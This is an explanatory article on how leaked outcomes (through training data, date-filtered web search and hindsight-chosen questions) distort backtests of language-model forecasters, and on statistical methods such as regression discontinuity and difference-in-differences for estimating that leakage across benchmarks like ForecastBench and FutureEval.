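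Starting the test period at a model's release date rather than its published cutoff can exclude a lot of test data. If Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, the date on its system card, a tester on 5 December would have about three months of events instead of five. For GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a cutoff in mid-2024, the loss is more than a year. Comparing several models excludes more data, because the latest boundary has to apply to all of them. The oldest reported cutoff in *BioStudyBench* is September 2025, and the shared boundary excludes nine months of possible test papers for that model, even before allowing for release dates.

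### Search results from after the as-of date

A forecaster normally reads the latest news before giving a probability, so many forecasting systems let the model search the web. Backtests commonly use a search engine's date filter to keep out later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works.

Researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They ran the searches on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. GPT-OSS-120B graded every page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also graded, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same grade 76 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were by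 one grade.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving strong evidence of the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. In another case the article was old, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages displayed the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war more or less gave the answer.

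El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. GPT-OSS-120B had an average Brier score of 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only the clean ones. With the pages graded 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108. This shows how much leaked pages can help when they exist, but the 93 questions are not a fair sample because El Lahib and colleagues chose them for having leaks. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

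Even if every page with later information were removed, the order of the search results could still suggest which subjects later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Few people searching for a city of many millions in 2018 would have had that institute in mind. Ranking pages by simple word matching, or with a search model trained before the as-of date, would avoid this problem but would probably find less useful pages.

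One fix is to have a second model screen the search results. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combine a date-restricted live search with a filter model that sees the as-of date and each result but not the question. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the four models they tested scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 56 to 61 with screened search, and 72 to 73 with only the date restriction. Each model scored at least 12.65 points higher with unscreened search than with screened search, more than the 11 points separating the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main comparison. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the filter kept only 40 to 43 per cent of the results and also removed legitimate material such as schedules of future events.

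In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, Ma and colleagues found later facts in 137, or 1.37 per cent. But a model reads several results for each question. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read eight results would see at least one leak in about a tenth of its attempts. Not every leaked fact reveals the answer, but a low rate per result can still affect many forecasts. Outcome dates can also be wrong. For one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the result had appeared on a date the search was still allowed to cover.

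Another approach is to save the pages before the outcome is known. In *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), a test from FutureSearch, the forecasting agent has no internet access and searches a stored collection. FutureSearch's agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question in advance. The first version had about 150 questions. The second, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), had 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, and FutureSearch lists 2,386 questions for the third.

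A stored page can't change, so later edits and sidebars are no longer a problem. But according to El Lahib and colleagues, the first version still used live Google to rank the pages, which leaves the bias that Paleka and colleagues found with "wuhan". The agent can also read only the pages someone collected, and nobody can now crawl the web of 2019, so this method works only for dates when someone was already saving pages. Ma and colleagues point out that models with newer cutoffs need new questions and new crawls.

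*Hindcast* (2026) avoids the need to plan ahead by using monthly archives of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The archives stay fixed once captured. It replays old prediction markets, where people bet on events, and lets the model search only posts from before each as-of date. However, relying on Reddit gives the model a narrow view of the news. When Argentina lost to Saudi Arabia at the 2022 football World Cup, the market's estimate of Argentina's chances fell sharply, while the model's forecast stayed closer to the steadier mood on Reddit.

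*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a stored archive with screened live search. Searching improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested, whereas clean pages gave almost no improvement in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment. The difference could be due to better search tools, stronger models, different questions or leaks that the screening missed, and the improvement alone is not enough to tell which.

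### Questions chosen with the outcome known

A model can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself, even when the archive is well kept. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure that it was no. Their second example is a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that she did not, because otherwise the question could not be graded yet. A template that inserts today's date gives the model part of the information it needs to work this out.

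Paleka and colleagues searched existing datasets for questions whose answers can be inferred from when they resolved. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in the dataset are like this. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10 per cent of the questions are trivial for anyone who knows that they had resolved by August 2024.

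The fix is to keep a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2036?" would then have to wait until 2036, even though the answer is already known to be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed sooner. This removes the logical clue but leaves fewer questions, especially about the distant future.

Writing new questions from old news would provide enough of them, but it creates a different bias. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions written from them tend to have the answer "yes". These questions also often contain details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One dataset, by Dai and colleagues, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near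 zero, but one who knew the question came from a news article would answer "yes".

To see how far such clues go, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset and tested it on later ones. Given only the questions, without any news, it correctly answered over 80 per cent of those with yes-or-no answers, where guessing would get 50, and as many as 80 per cent of those with four options. When the team generated new four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, still more than twice the rate from guessing.

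Some dataset builders add altered copies of their questions with the opposite answer, so that "yes" is no longer the safer guess. Paleka and colleagues found that these questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. Altered copies also don't restore the questions that news coverage leaves out. For example, someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer would be zero, but reporters would have stopped writing about it, so nobody would later think to ask the question.

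Questions posted on forecasting sites before the outcome was known avoid much of this hindsight. The small model got only 55 per cent right on questions from Metaculus and 59 per cent on those from Manifold, both much closer to guessing. But testers who rely on these sites can use only the questions that members happened to ask.

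## Why waiting for new outcomes gives few, late and short-range tests

A prospective test avoids the leaks described so far, provided the tester records the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The outcomes then cannot be in the training data or search results, and cannot have influenced the choice of questions. The tester also doesn't need to trust the developer's cutoff date or keep the model off the live web. But the test cannot cover past years, and the tester must wait for the events before scoring the forecasts.

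### The clean window

Testers who can't wait run a backtest on events from after the model's cutoff. Let $C$ be the cutoff, $D$ today's date and $h$ the horizon, meaning how far ahead the model has to forecast. The as-of date can't be earlier than $C$, or the model will have read text from after it. It can't be later than $D - h$ either, because the outcome would still be unknown. The as-of dates therefore span a period of length

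$$D - C - h.$$

On 5 December 2026, the window for Claude Fable 5.1 is five months long. Test forecasts one month ahead can start from dates in the first four months of the window, and forecasts three months ahead from dates in the first two. Forecasts six months ahead can't be tested yet.

Other recent models are in a similar position. The table uses developers' dates where available, taken from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The release date for GPT-6 Astra is the date it launched on Amazon's cloud service, from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a software directory entry, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

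| Model | Reported cutoff | Release in 2026 | Window from cutoff | Window from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June | 10 months | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 8 September | 7 months | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September | 5 months | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November | 5 months | under 1 month |

A model's window grows by a day every day, but developers replace their models before it gets long, so a tester who wants results for the newest model has to start again with each release. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for twelve weeks, and Fable 5.1 was the newest for ten, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 19 November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra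 reached Amazon's service.

The delay is worse for long-range forecasts. If someone asked Fable 5 on its release day to predict events a year ahead, the answers could not be scored until 9 June 2027. That is also the earliest date Anthropic may retire the model, and Anthropic has already released two successors. The scores would still measure what a model from 2026 could do, but they would come too late for anyone choosing between models in 2026. They would also cover only one year, and collecting one-year-ahead results for ten separate years would take ten years.

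Comparing models shortens the window further. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a window of about 16 months by itself, but only five months in a comparison with Fable 5.1. Even the 16 months depends on using the right cutoff date. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge, while its help page gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. The window has to start at the later date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most capable models usually have the latest cutoffs, so the models people most want to test have the fewest usable questions.

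When models are tested on questions from the same period, those with later cutoffs also have the advantage of more recent training data. This problem arose in the third version of FutureSearch's test on stored web pages. The questions had as-of dates in late April and May 2026, and the models' cutoffs ranged from June 2025 to May 2026. The model with the oldest cutoff therefore had to rely on the stored pages for about ten months of news. Claude Opus 5 had the newest cutoff, and its training period overlapped the as-of dates. FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5's training data included the outcomes and found none, but warned that the more recent news in that data may have helped the model search.

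### How many questions a comparison needs

A short window might be enough if it contained many questions. The number needed depends on how close the models' average scores are and how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ questions, and the tester subtracts one model's Brier score from the other's on each question. If these differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

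By the usual convention, the result is statistically significant if the average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference $\delta$ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

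If $\sigma$ is 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes $n = 28^2 = 784$ questions. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 196, and 0.005 takes 3,136.

A difference of 0.01 is worth detecting because the best and worst of the nine agents in FutureSearch's test were only 0.033 apart, on a score that combines yes-or-no and numeric questions. The assumed $\sigma$ looks realistic, if slightly low. With 2,386 questions, FutureSearch found that a gap of 0.006 between GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol was not. A standard deviation of up to about 0.14 would fit those results, and at 0.14 a test would need 1,537 questions instead of 784.

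The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions from the same few months often aren't. Suppose a tester asks whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates in September, whether mortgage rates will fall below 6 per cent and whether the dollar will weaken. A model that was more confident of a cut than another model may score better on all three questions if the cut happens and worse on all three if it doesn't. When comparing the models, the tester therefore learns little more from the three questions than from one.

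If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have correlation $\rho$, the tester needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many questions as with independent questions. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, both assumed for illustration, the factor is 2.5, so the tester needs 1,960 questions instead of 784.

When many questions depend on the same event, a model can benefit from gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about American politics in 2025, when either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election in between. An honest forecaster would hedge on every question that depends on the winner. Another could pick a winner and answer everything as if that candidate had already won. This would score very badly half the time and very well the other half, so it would have a much better chance of ranking first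 than honest probabilities would. To expose the gamble, the tester would need questions that depend on other elections, because more questions about 2025 would all depend on the same one.

### ForecastBench and FutureX

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gets large numbers of questions by generating many automatically. Some are about how a published series will move, such as a share price or an economic statistic, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes two leaderboards. A system enters the preliminary leaderboard after at least 225 of the automatically generated questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission, and the main one after 50 days. If someone had submitted Claude Fable 5.2 on its release day, it would reach the main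 leaderboard on 29 December 2026.

A ten-day test gives results quickly, but only on events in those ten days. Counting the questions can also overstate the evidence, since many share prices rise or fall together on the same news.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several models with its own search process. Nine months earlier, the superforecasters were still clearly ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives them a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model.

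The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The Institute estimates how they would have done on later questions and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the new round would go out of date too.

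Preventing outcome leakage also doesn't stop a model from copying other people's forecasts. Systems answering ForecastBench's market questions can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. A system may therefore score well on these questions mainly by staying close to the market price.

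The same analysis found that ForecastBench's published index can't be compared across dates. The superforecasters' underlying score stayed the same over four months, but their index fell by 4.7 points because the reference point used for rescaling had moved.

FutureX also asks AI agents about unresolved events and keeps adding new questions. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists results for a single week, split into four levels of difficulty. The leading system, Milkyway, scored 60.9 overall, with 82.3 on the second level and 45.9 on the fourth. MiroFlow came second with 57.5 overall. Both ran on GPT-5.4, so the gap must come from something else, such as the search tools, the instructions or luck.

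Ma and colleagues argue that live tests like these are hard to repeat, because a later model has to answer new questions with different web pages available. A higher score may come from a better model or from easier questions. FutureX's old questions are available as the FutureX-Past dataset, but its documentation warns that the outcomes may already be in newer models' training data.

### FutureEval

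The forecasting site Metaculus runs a live test called FutureEval, in which people and models answer the same questions at the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the site gives the major models a fixed prompt and ranks them as questions resolve. It also holds tournaments for forecasting bots that outside developers build from one or more models. The main tournament starts every four months, and a smaller one starts every two weeks.

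In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots using only the other questions, combined their forecasts into one, and compared this with the professionals' combined forecast. The resulting head-to-head score is zero when the two teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

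| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to about one in a year, then to 0.26 in summer. The summer difference was too small to show which team was better ($p = 0.935$), though this doesn't prove that they were equal. In spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been nearly five points better or the bots more than two. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 shared questions, or four seasons at 99 each.

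A few large wins can also decide a result this close. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but the bots nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

FutureEval is better at separating strong forecasters from weak ones. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Because Metaculus picks the ten by their results on separate questions, a gap this large is good evidence that its rankings reflect skill. Small differences in rank are much weaker evidence of skill. Among the bots that Metaculus ran in spring, GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 came twelfth with 5.9, yet their confidence intervals overlapped.

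These rankings can help someone choose a forecasting system for the next few months. They are less informative about longer forecasts, since every question in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, makes this objection to Metaculus's tests generally, and the spring dates support it.

Six seasons of results aren't a year-by-year test of one model either. The bots and the questions change each season, so the scores mix improvements in AI with differences between periods. Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four seasons and thought the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout. The series also begins only in 2024. A live test can't show an investor how a model would have forecast during the 2008 financial crisis or the first year of Covid, however many new questions are added.

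## Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot separate memory from skill

A tester who wants results for 2008 or 2020 has to use questions from before the model's cutoff and then work out how much memory helped. Testers usually judge this by comparing the model's scores on events before and after the cutoff. That comparison can mislead them, because a model can do much better on the earlier events without remembering any of the outcomes, and it can score about the same on both even if it remembers some.

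### Models that fail the check on questions they could not have memorised

Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions that resolved after the models' training had ended. They took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's archive, all of which came from prediction markets and forecasting sites and resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's reported cutoff, split them at the middle date, and compared the older half with the newer half.

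Some periods are harder to predict than others, so they scored each model against the crowd. If $c$ is the forecast on the market or site before the outcome and $P$ is the model's forecast, the score is

$$(c - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2,$$

which is positive when the model beats the crowd. Four of the five models scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who ran the usual check would have accused GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 of remembering outcomes that came after their reported cutoffs.

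A model can fall further behind the crowd as the questions get newer, even if it has never seen an answer, because its background information goes out of date while the crowd keeps reading the news. GPT-5, for example, has a reported cutoff of September 2024, so its training data covers a good deal of the background to events that winter and much less of the background to events in 2026.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, and its questions covered only March to July 2026. Its gap was 0.017, too small to be significant. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gap seems to depend on how long a period the questions cover.

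This result doesn't fully support Zhang and Stadie's further claim that the reported cutoffs are accurate. They reason that a model with a later true cutoff should have kept its gap. But if GPT-5's training data ran a few months past September 2024, leakage would create a gap over the long period and none between March and July 2026, which is what they found. Recency is still the more likely explanation for four models from three developers, but a little leakage just after the reported cutoffs could have contributed.

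### How much leakage the scores allow

Zhang and Stadie prove that the check can't be rescued by adding more questions. Let $g$ be the time from the model's cutoff to the date a question resolves, so that $g$ is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Let $x$ be the question's difficulty, measured for example by the crowd's forecast. The tester observes $m(x,g)$, the model's average Brier score on such questions. This equals the score the model would have earned from legitimate information, $m_0$, minus the improvement from leakage, $L$:

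$$m(x,g) = m_0(x,g) - L(x,g), \qquad L \ge 0, \qquad L = 0 \text{ when } g \ge 0.$$

The second condition holds because a model can't remember an outcome from after its cutoff. Any effect of recency is part of $m_0$, which may vary with $g$ in any way. The tester wants to know the average inflation before the cutoff, $B = \mathbb{E}[L \mid g < 0]$.

After the cutoff, $m_0$ is simply the observed score. Before it, the tester sees only the difference between $m_0$ and $L$. The honest score $m_0$ could be as low as $m$, if there was no leakage, or as high as 1, the worst possible Brier score. All the data can establish is therefore that

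$$0 \le B \le \mathbb{E}[1 - m \mid g < 0].$$

Every value in this range fits equally well. If the honest score before the cutoff was $m + t(1-m)$, for any $t$ between 0 and 1, then leakage was $t(1-m)$, and subtracting it gives $m$. More questions improve the estimate of $m$ but don't narrow the range.

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it. Leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Here are three explanations that fit the scores equally well:

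| Explanation | Honest score before cutoff | Leakage | Observed before | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model had fresher knowledge of the earlier period and remembered no outcomes | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Honest performance was the same in both periods, and memory explains the whole gap | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| The earlier questions were harder, and memory more than made up for it | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

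The third explanation also shows why similar scores do not rule out leakage. If the model had scored 0.21 in both periods but would have scored 0.25 before the cutoff without leakage, then leakage would have improved its earlier score by 0.04 without creating a gap.

A leakage of 0.85 is absurd in practice, and a tester could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the honest forecasts were no worse than the 0.25 baseline. The maximum would then be 0.10. Overconfident models can do worse than 0.25, though, and Zhang and Stadie found that one of their models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gave severely overconfident probabilities. Even within the narrower range, leakage could have removed anywhere from none to 40 per cent of the honest error.

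### Single forecasts and small samples

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a related result about individual answers. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on everything up to its cutoff, and $\theta_t$ the parameters that the same training would have produced using only data up to an earlier date $t$. Let $\delta_\theta(Q)$ be the answer that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to question $Q$. A researcher running a backtest wants $\delta_{\theta_t}(Q)$ but can observe only $\delta_\theta(Q)$.

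Suppose the researcher asks the model to forecast, as of December 2007, whether the US economy will be in recession in 2008. If the model answers yes, it may have reasoned well from the evidence of 2007, or it may remember the financial crisis. If it answers no, it may have misjudged the evidence, or it may have used later accounts of what forecasters believed in 2007 to give an answer that suits the date. In either case, a model trained only on data up to 2007 might have given the same answer or a different one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the observed answer doesn't rule out any answer the earlier model could have given, and that an instruction to ignore later data doesn't change this, because the parameters stay the same.

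The proof assumes nothing about how $\theta$ and $\theta_t$ are related. This makes it hard to dispute, but it also means the proof can't show how often the two models would disagree. They might agree on almost every question about a stable subject, but finding out whether they do requires evidence besides the forecasts. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, reach a similar condition, showing that a researcher can draw conclusions from a model's average loss only with a guarantee about what its training data contained.

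Many researchers report results from before the cutoff as their main finding and add a small sample from after it as a robustness check. If accuracy is similar in both, they argue, memory can't have mattered much. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that the small sample makes the comparison too imprecise. When there are many more questions before the cutoff than after it, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

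$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after the cutoff and $n$ is the number of questions there. Their own sample for monthly figures such as unemployment had 17 months after GPT-4o's cutoff. With $n = 17$ and an accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is 12 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy, the true fall would have to be about 34 points, or 2.8 standard errors. A study could find 70 per cent accuracy before the cutoff and 55 per cent after it, report no significant difference, and owe all 15 points to memory.

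Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend making the post-cutoff sample the main analysis if it is large enough to be informative. If it is too small for that, comparing it with the pre-cutoff sample won't help.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To estimate leakage, a tester needs a justified estimate of how the model would have scored on pre-cutoff data without it. Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to get one.

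One uses the exact date of the cutoff. A model's background knowledge goes stale gradually, so its honest score should be almost the same for a question that resolved a week before the cutoff as for one that resolved a week after. Memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the Brier score suddenly gets worse there, the likely reason is that the model has lost the help of memory. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Let $m_{\text{before}}$ and $m_{\text{after}}$ be the average scores on equally difficult questions that resolve just before and just after the cutoff. Provided $m_0$ has no jump of its own there, the difference between them is the leakage just before the cutoff:

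$$m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}} = L_{\text{before}}.$$

If the Brier score in the example gradually rises to 0.17 by the last days before the cutoff and starts at 0.19 just after it, leakage near the cutoff lowers the score by 0.02.

This estimates leakage only for questions close to the cutoff. The model may remember events from two years earlier much better, because people have had longer to write about them. To estimate leakage over the whole earlier period, the tester would have to extend the post-cutoff trend in scores backwards and assume that scores without leakage would have followed it.

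The jump can also be too small or too large even near the cutoff. It shrinks if little news from the last few weeks before the cutoff reached the training data, because the model's memory then fades early. It also shrinks when events are all but decided before they formally resolve, such as a lawsuit after closing arguments, because the model can forecast them well just after the cutoff. Leaked outcomes can enlarge the jump by making a model's other forecasts worse. When Zhang and Stadie tested the method on their model with planted answers, they measured a jump of 0.052 at the right date, about twice the true average gain per question of 0.024. Part of the difference came from the model's lean towards "no", which hurt it most on questions from after the cutoff. The copy trained on the same articles without the outcomes had a jump of only 0.012, which was not significant.

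### Comparing with a clean model

The other method uses a control, a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score gets worse by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, while the control's gets worse by 0.04 on the same questions. If recency affects both models equally, it explains 0.04 of the change, and the remaining 0.02 is leakage. In symbols, with $\Delta$ for the change in the tested model's score and $\Delta_0$ for the change in the control's,

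$$B = \Delta - \Delta_0.$$

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The tester can then correct the earlier score by adding the leakage back, which turns 0.15 into 0.17.

The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But without leakage, the two models' scores would have to change by the same amount over time. A weak control may forecast badly throughout and so decline little, which would lead the tester to attribute too much of the tested model's decline to leakage. A control whose knowledge becomes outdated faster than the tested model's would lead the tester to underestimate leakage. The tester can't check this condition directly, because nobody knows what the tested model would have scored before the cutoff without leakage. The best available check is whether the two models' scores decline in parallel during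 a later period when neither has seen the outcomes.

A tester could train a control model, but its training cutoff would have to come before all the test questions to keep them out of its training data. Zhang and Stadie think such a model would be too out of date to stand in for the one under test.

Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect leakage without a control, by asking each question in several wordings and averaging the answers. If forecasts are well calibrated, events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. If partial memory pulls forecasts towards the outcome, events with high forecasts happen more often than the forecasts imply. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, so the tester has to correct for it first. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the result was significant with one standard correction but not with another, and Zhang and Stadie consider it only suggestive. The method also cannot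 detect complete memory, because forecasts that equal the outcomes have no errors to examine.

### Audits of released models

Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods to audit four released models. They measured each model's score relative to two controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions that resolved within 90 days of the model's reported cutoff, and looked for a jump in that relative score at the cutoff.

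| Model | Reported cutoff | Jump | 95% interval | Smallest jump with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant, but the last column shows that this rules out little. In the planted-answer experiment, sixteen documents about each question improved the Brier score by about 0.04, and the test would probably have missed a jump of that size in all four models. The upper end of each interval better indicates which jumps the test excludes. For DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the data are hard to reconcile with a jump much above 0.055, provided the controls were suitable. Leakage on older questions could still be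 larger.

They also applied difference-in-differences to five models, with July 2025 as the dividing line and GPT-5 as the control. Before the adjustment, the models scored between 0.006 and 0.060 higher on the earlier questions. After it, the differences ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly positive. The gap for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the main target, fell from 0.060 to 0.020. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as a deliberately weak control, the estimate was 0.055, so the choice of control affected the result more than any leakage the test could detect.

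This result is weak evidence about whether Qwen3.5 remembers outcomes. Its cutoff is known only to be some time in 2026, so July 2025 probably falls within its training period. Its training data could include outcomes from both before and after that date, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out. Its score also declined at a different rate from GPT-5's in months whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a good match.

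A different control did show a jump for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench archives forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes existed, so these forecasts can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with the archived forecasts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, on the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (interval 0.057 to 0.124). The jump in the earlier test was only 0.034, perhaps because the controls there, which had January 2026 cutoffs, had memorized some of the same outcomes.

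The estimate uses 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Zhang and Stadie also tested dates with no cutoff, where the method should find no jump, and found jumps as large as 0.048. One of these, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, was statistically significant, so the stated interval for the December jump is probably too narrow. But the December jump is well above the false ones, and it stayed significant when they widened the period to 120 days on each side (0.061) or narrowed it to 60 (0.087). This is reasonably good evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes from the months before its cutoff.

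The clearest drops were in programming. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their contest dates, and its maintainers publish how often each model solves each problem. Using models with later cutoffs as controls, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant abrupt change at the other dates tested. Adjusting for problem difficulty hardly changed GPT-4o's drop but reduced Claude's to 7.9 points, which was no longer quite significant.

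Newer models gave less clear results on the same problems. GPT-5-Mini and a version of Kimi K2 had no detectable jump. A version of DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps two and three months before its cutoff but not at the cutoff. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, which leakage can't explain. The controls had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption that their scores would change in parallel was false.

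Even for GPT-4o, the jump couldn't be turned into a corrected score for the whole period before the cutoff. Extending the trend from after the cutoff backwards gave corrections from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the curve and the length of the period used to fit it. Zhang and Stadie also tried using an older GPT-4 model as a control. Its cutoff came before all the problems, so it couldn't have memorized them, but its results over time were too unlike GPT-4o's for the comparison to work.

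### Models that cannot know the outcome

Point-in-time models offer another kind of reference, because their training data end on a known date. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used them to study forecasts based on texts from the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the US Federal Reserve that sets interest rates. They collected 429 of the committee's statements and minutes from 2000 to 2026. Their main reference was ChronoGPT, a series of 1.55-billion-parameter models, one for each year-end cutoff from 1999 to 2024. They compared it with seven ordinary open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral families.

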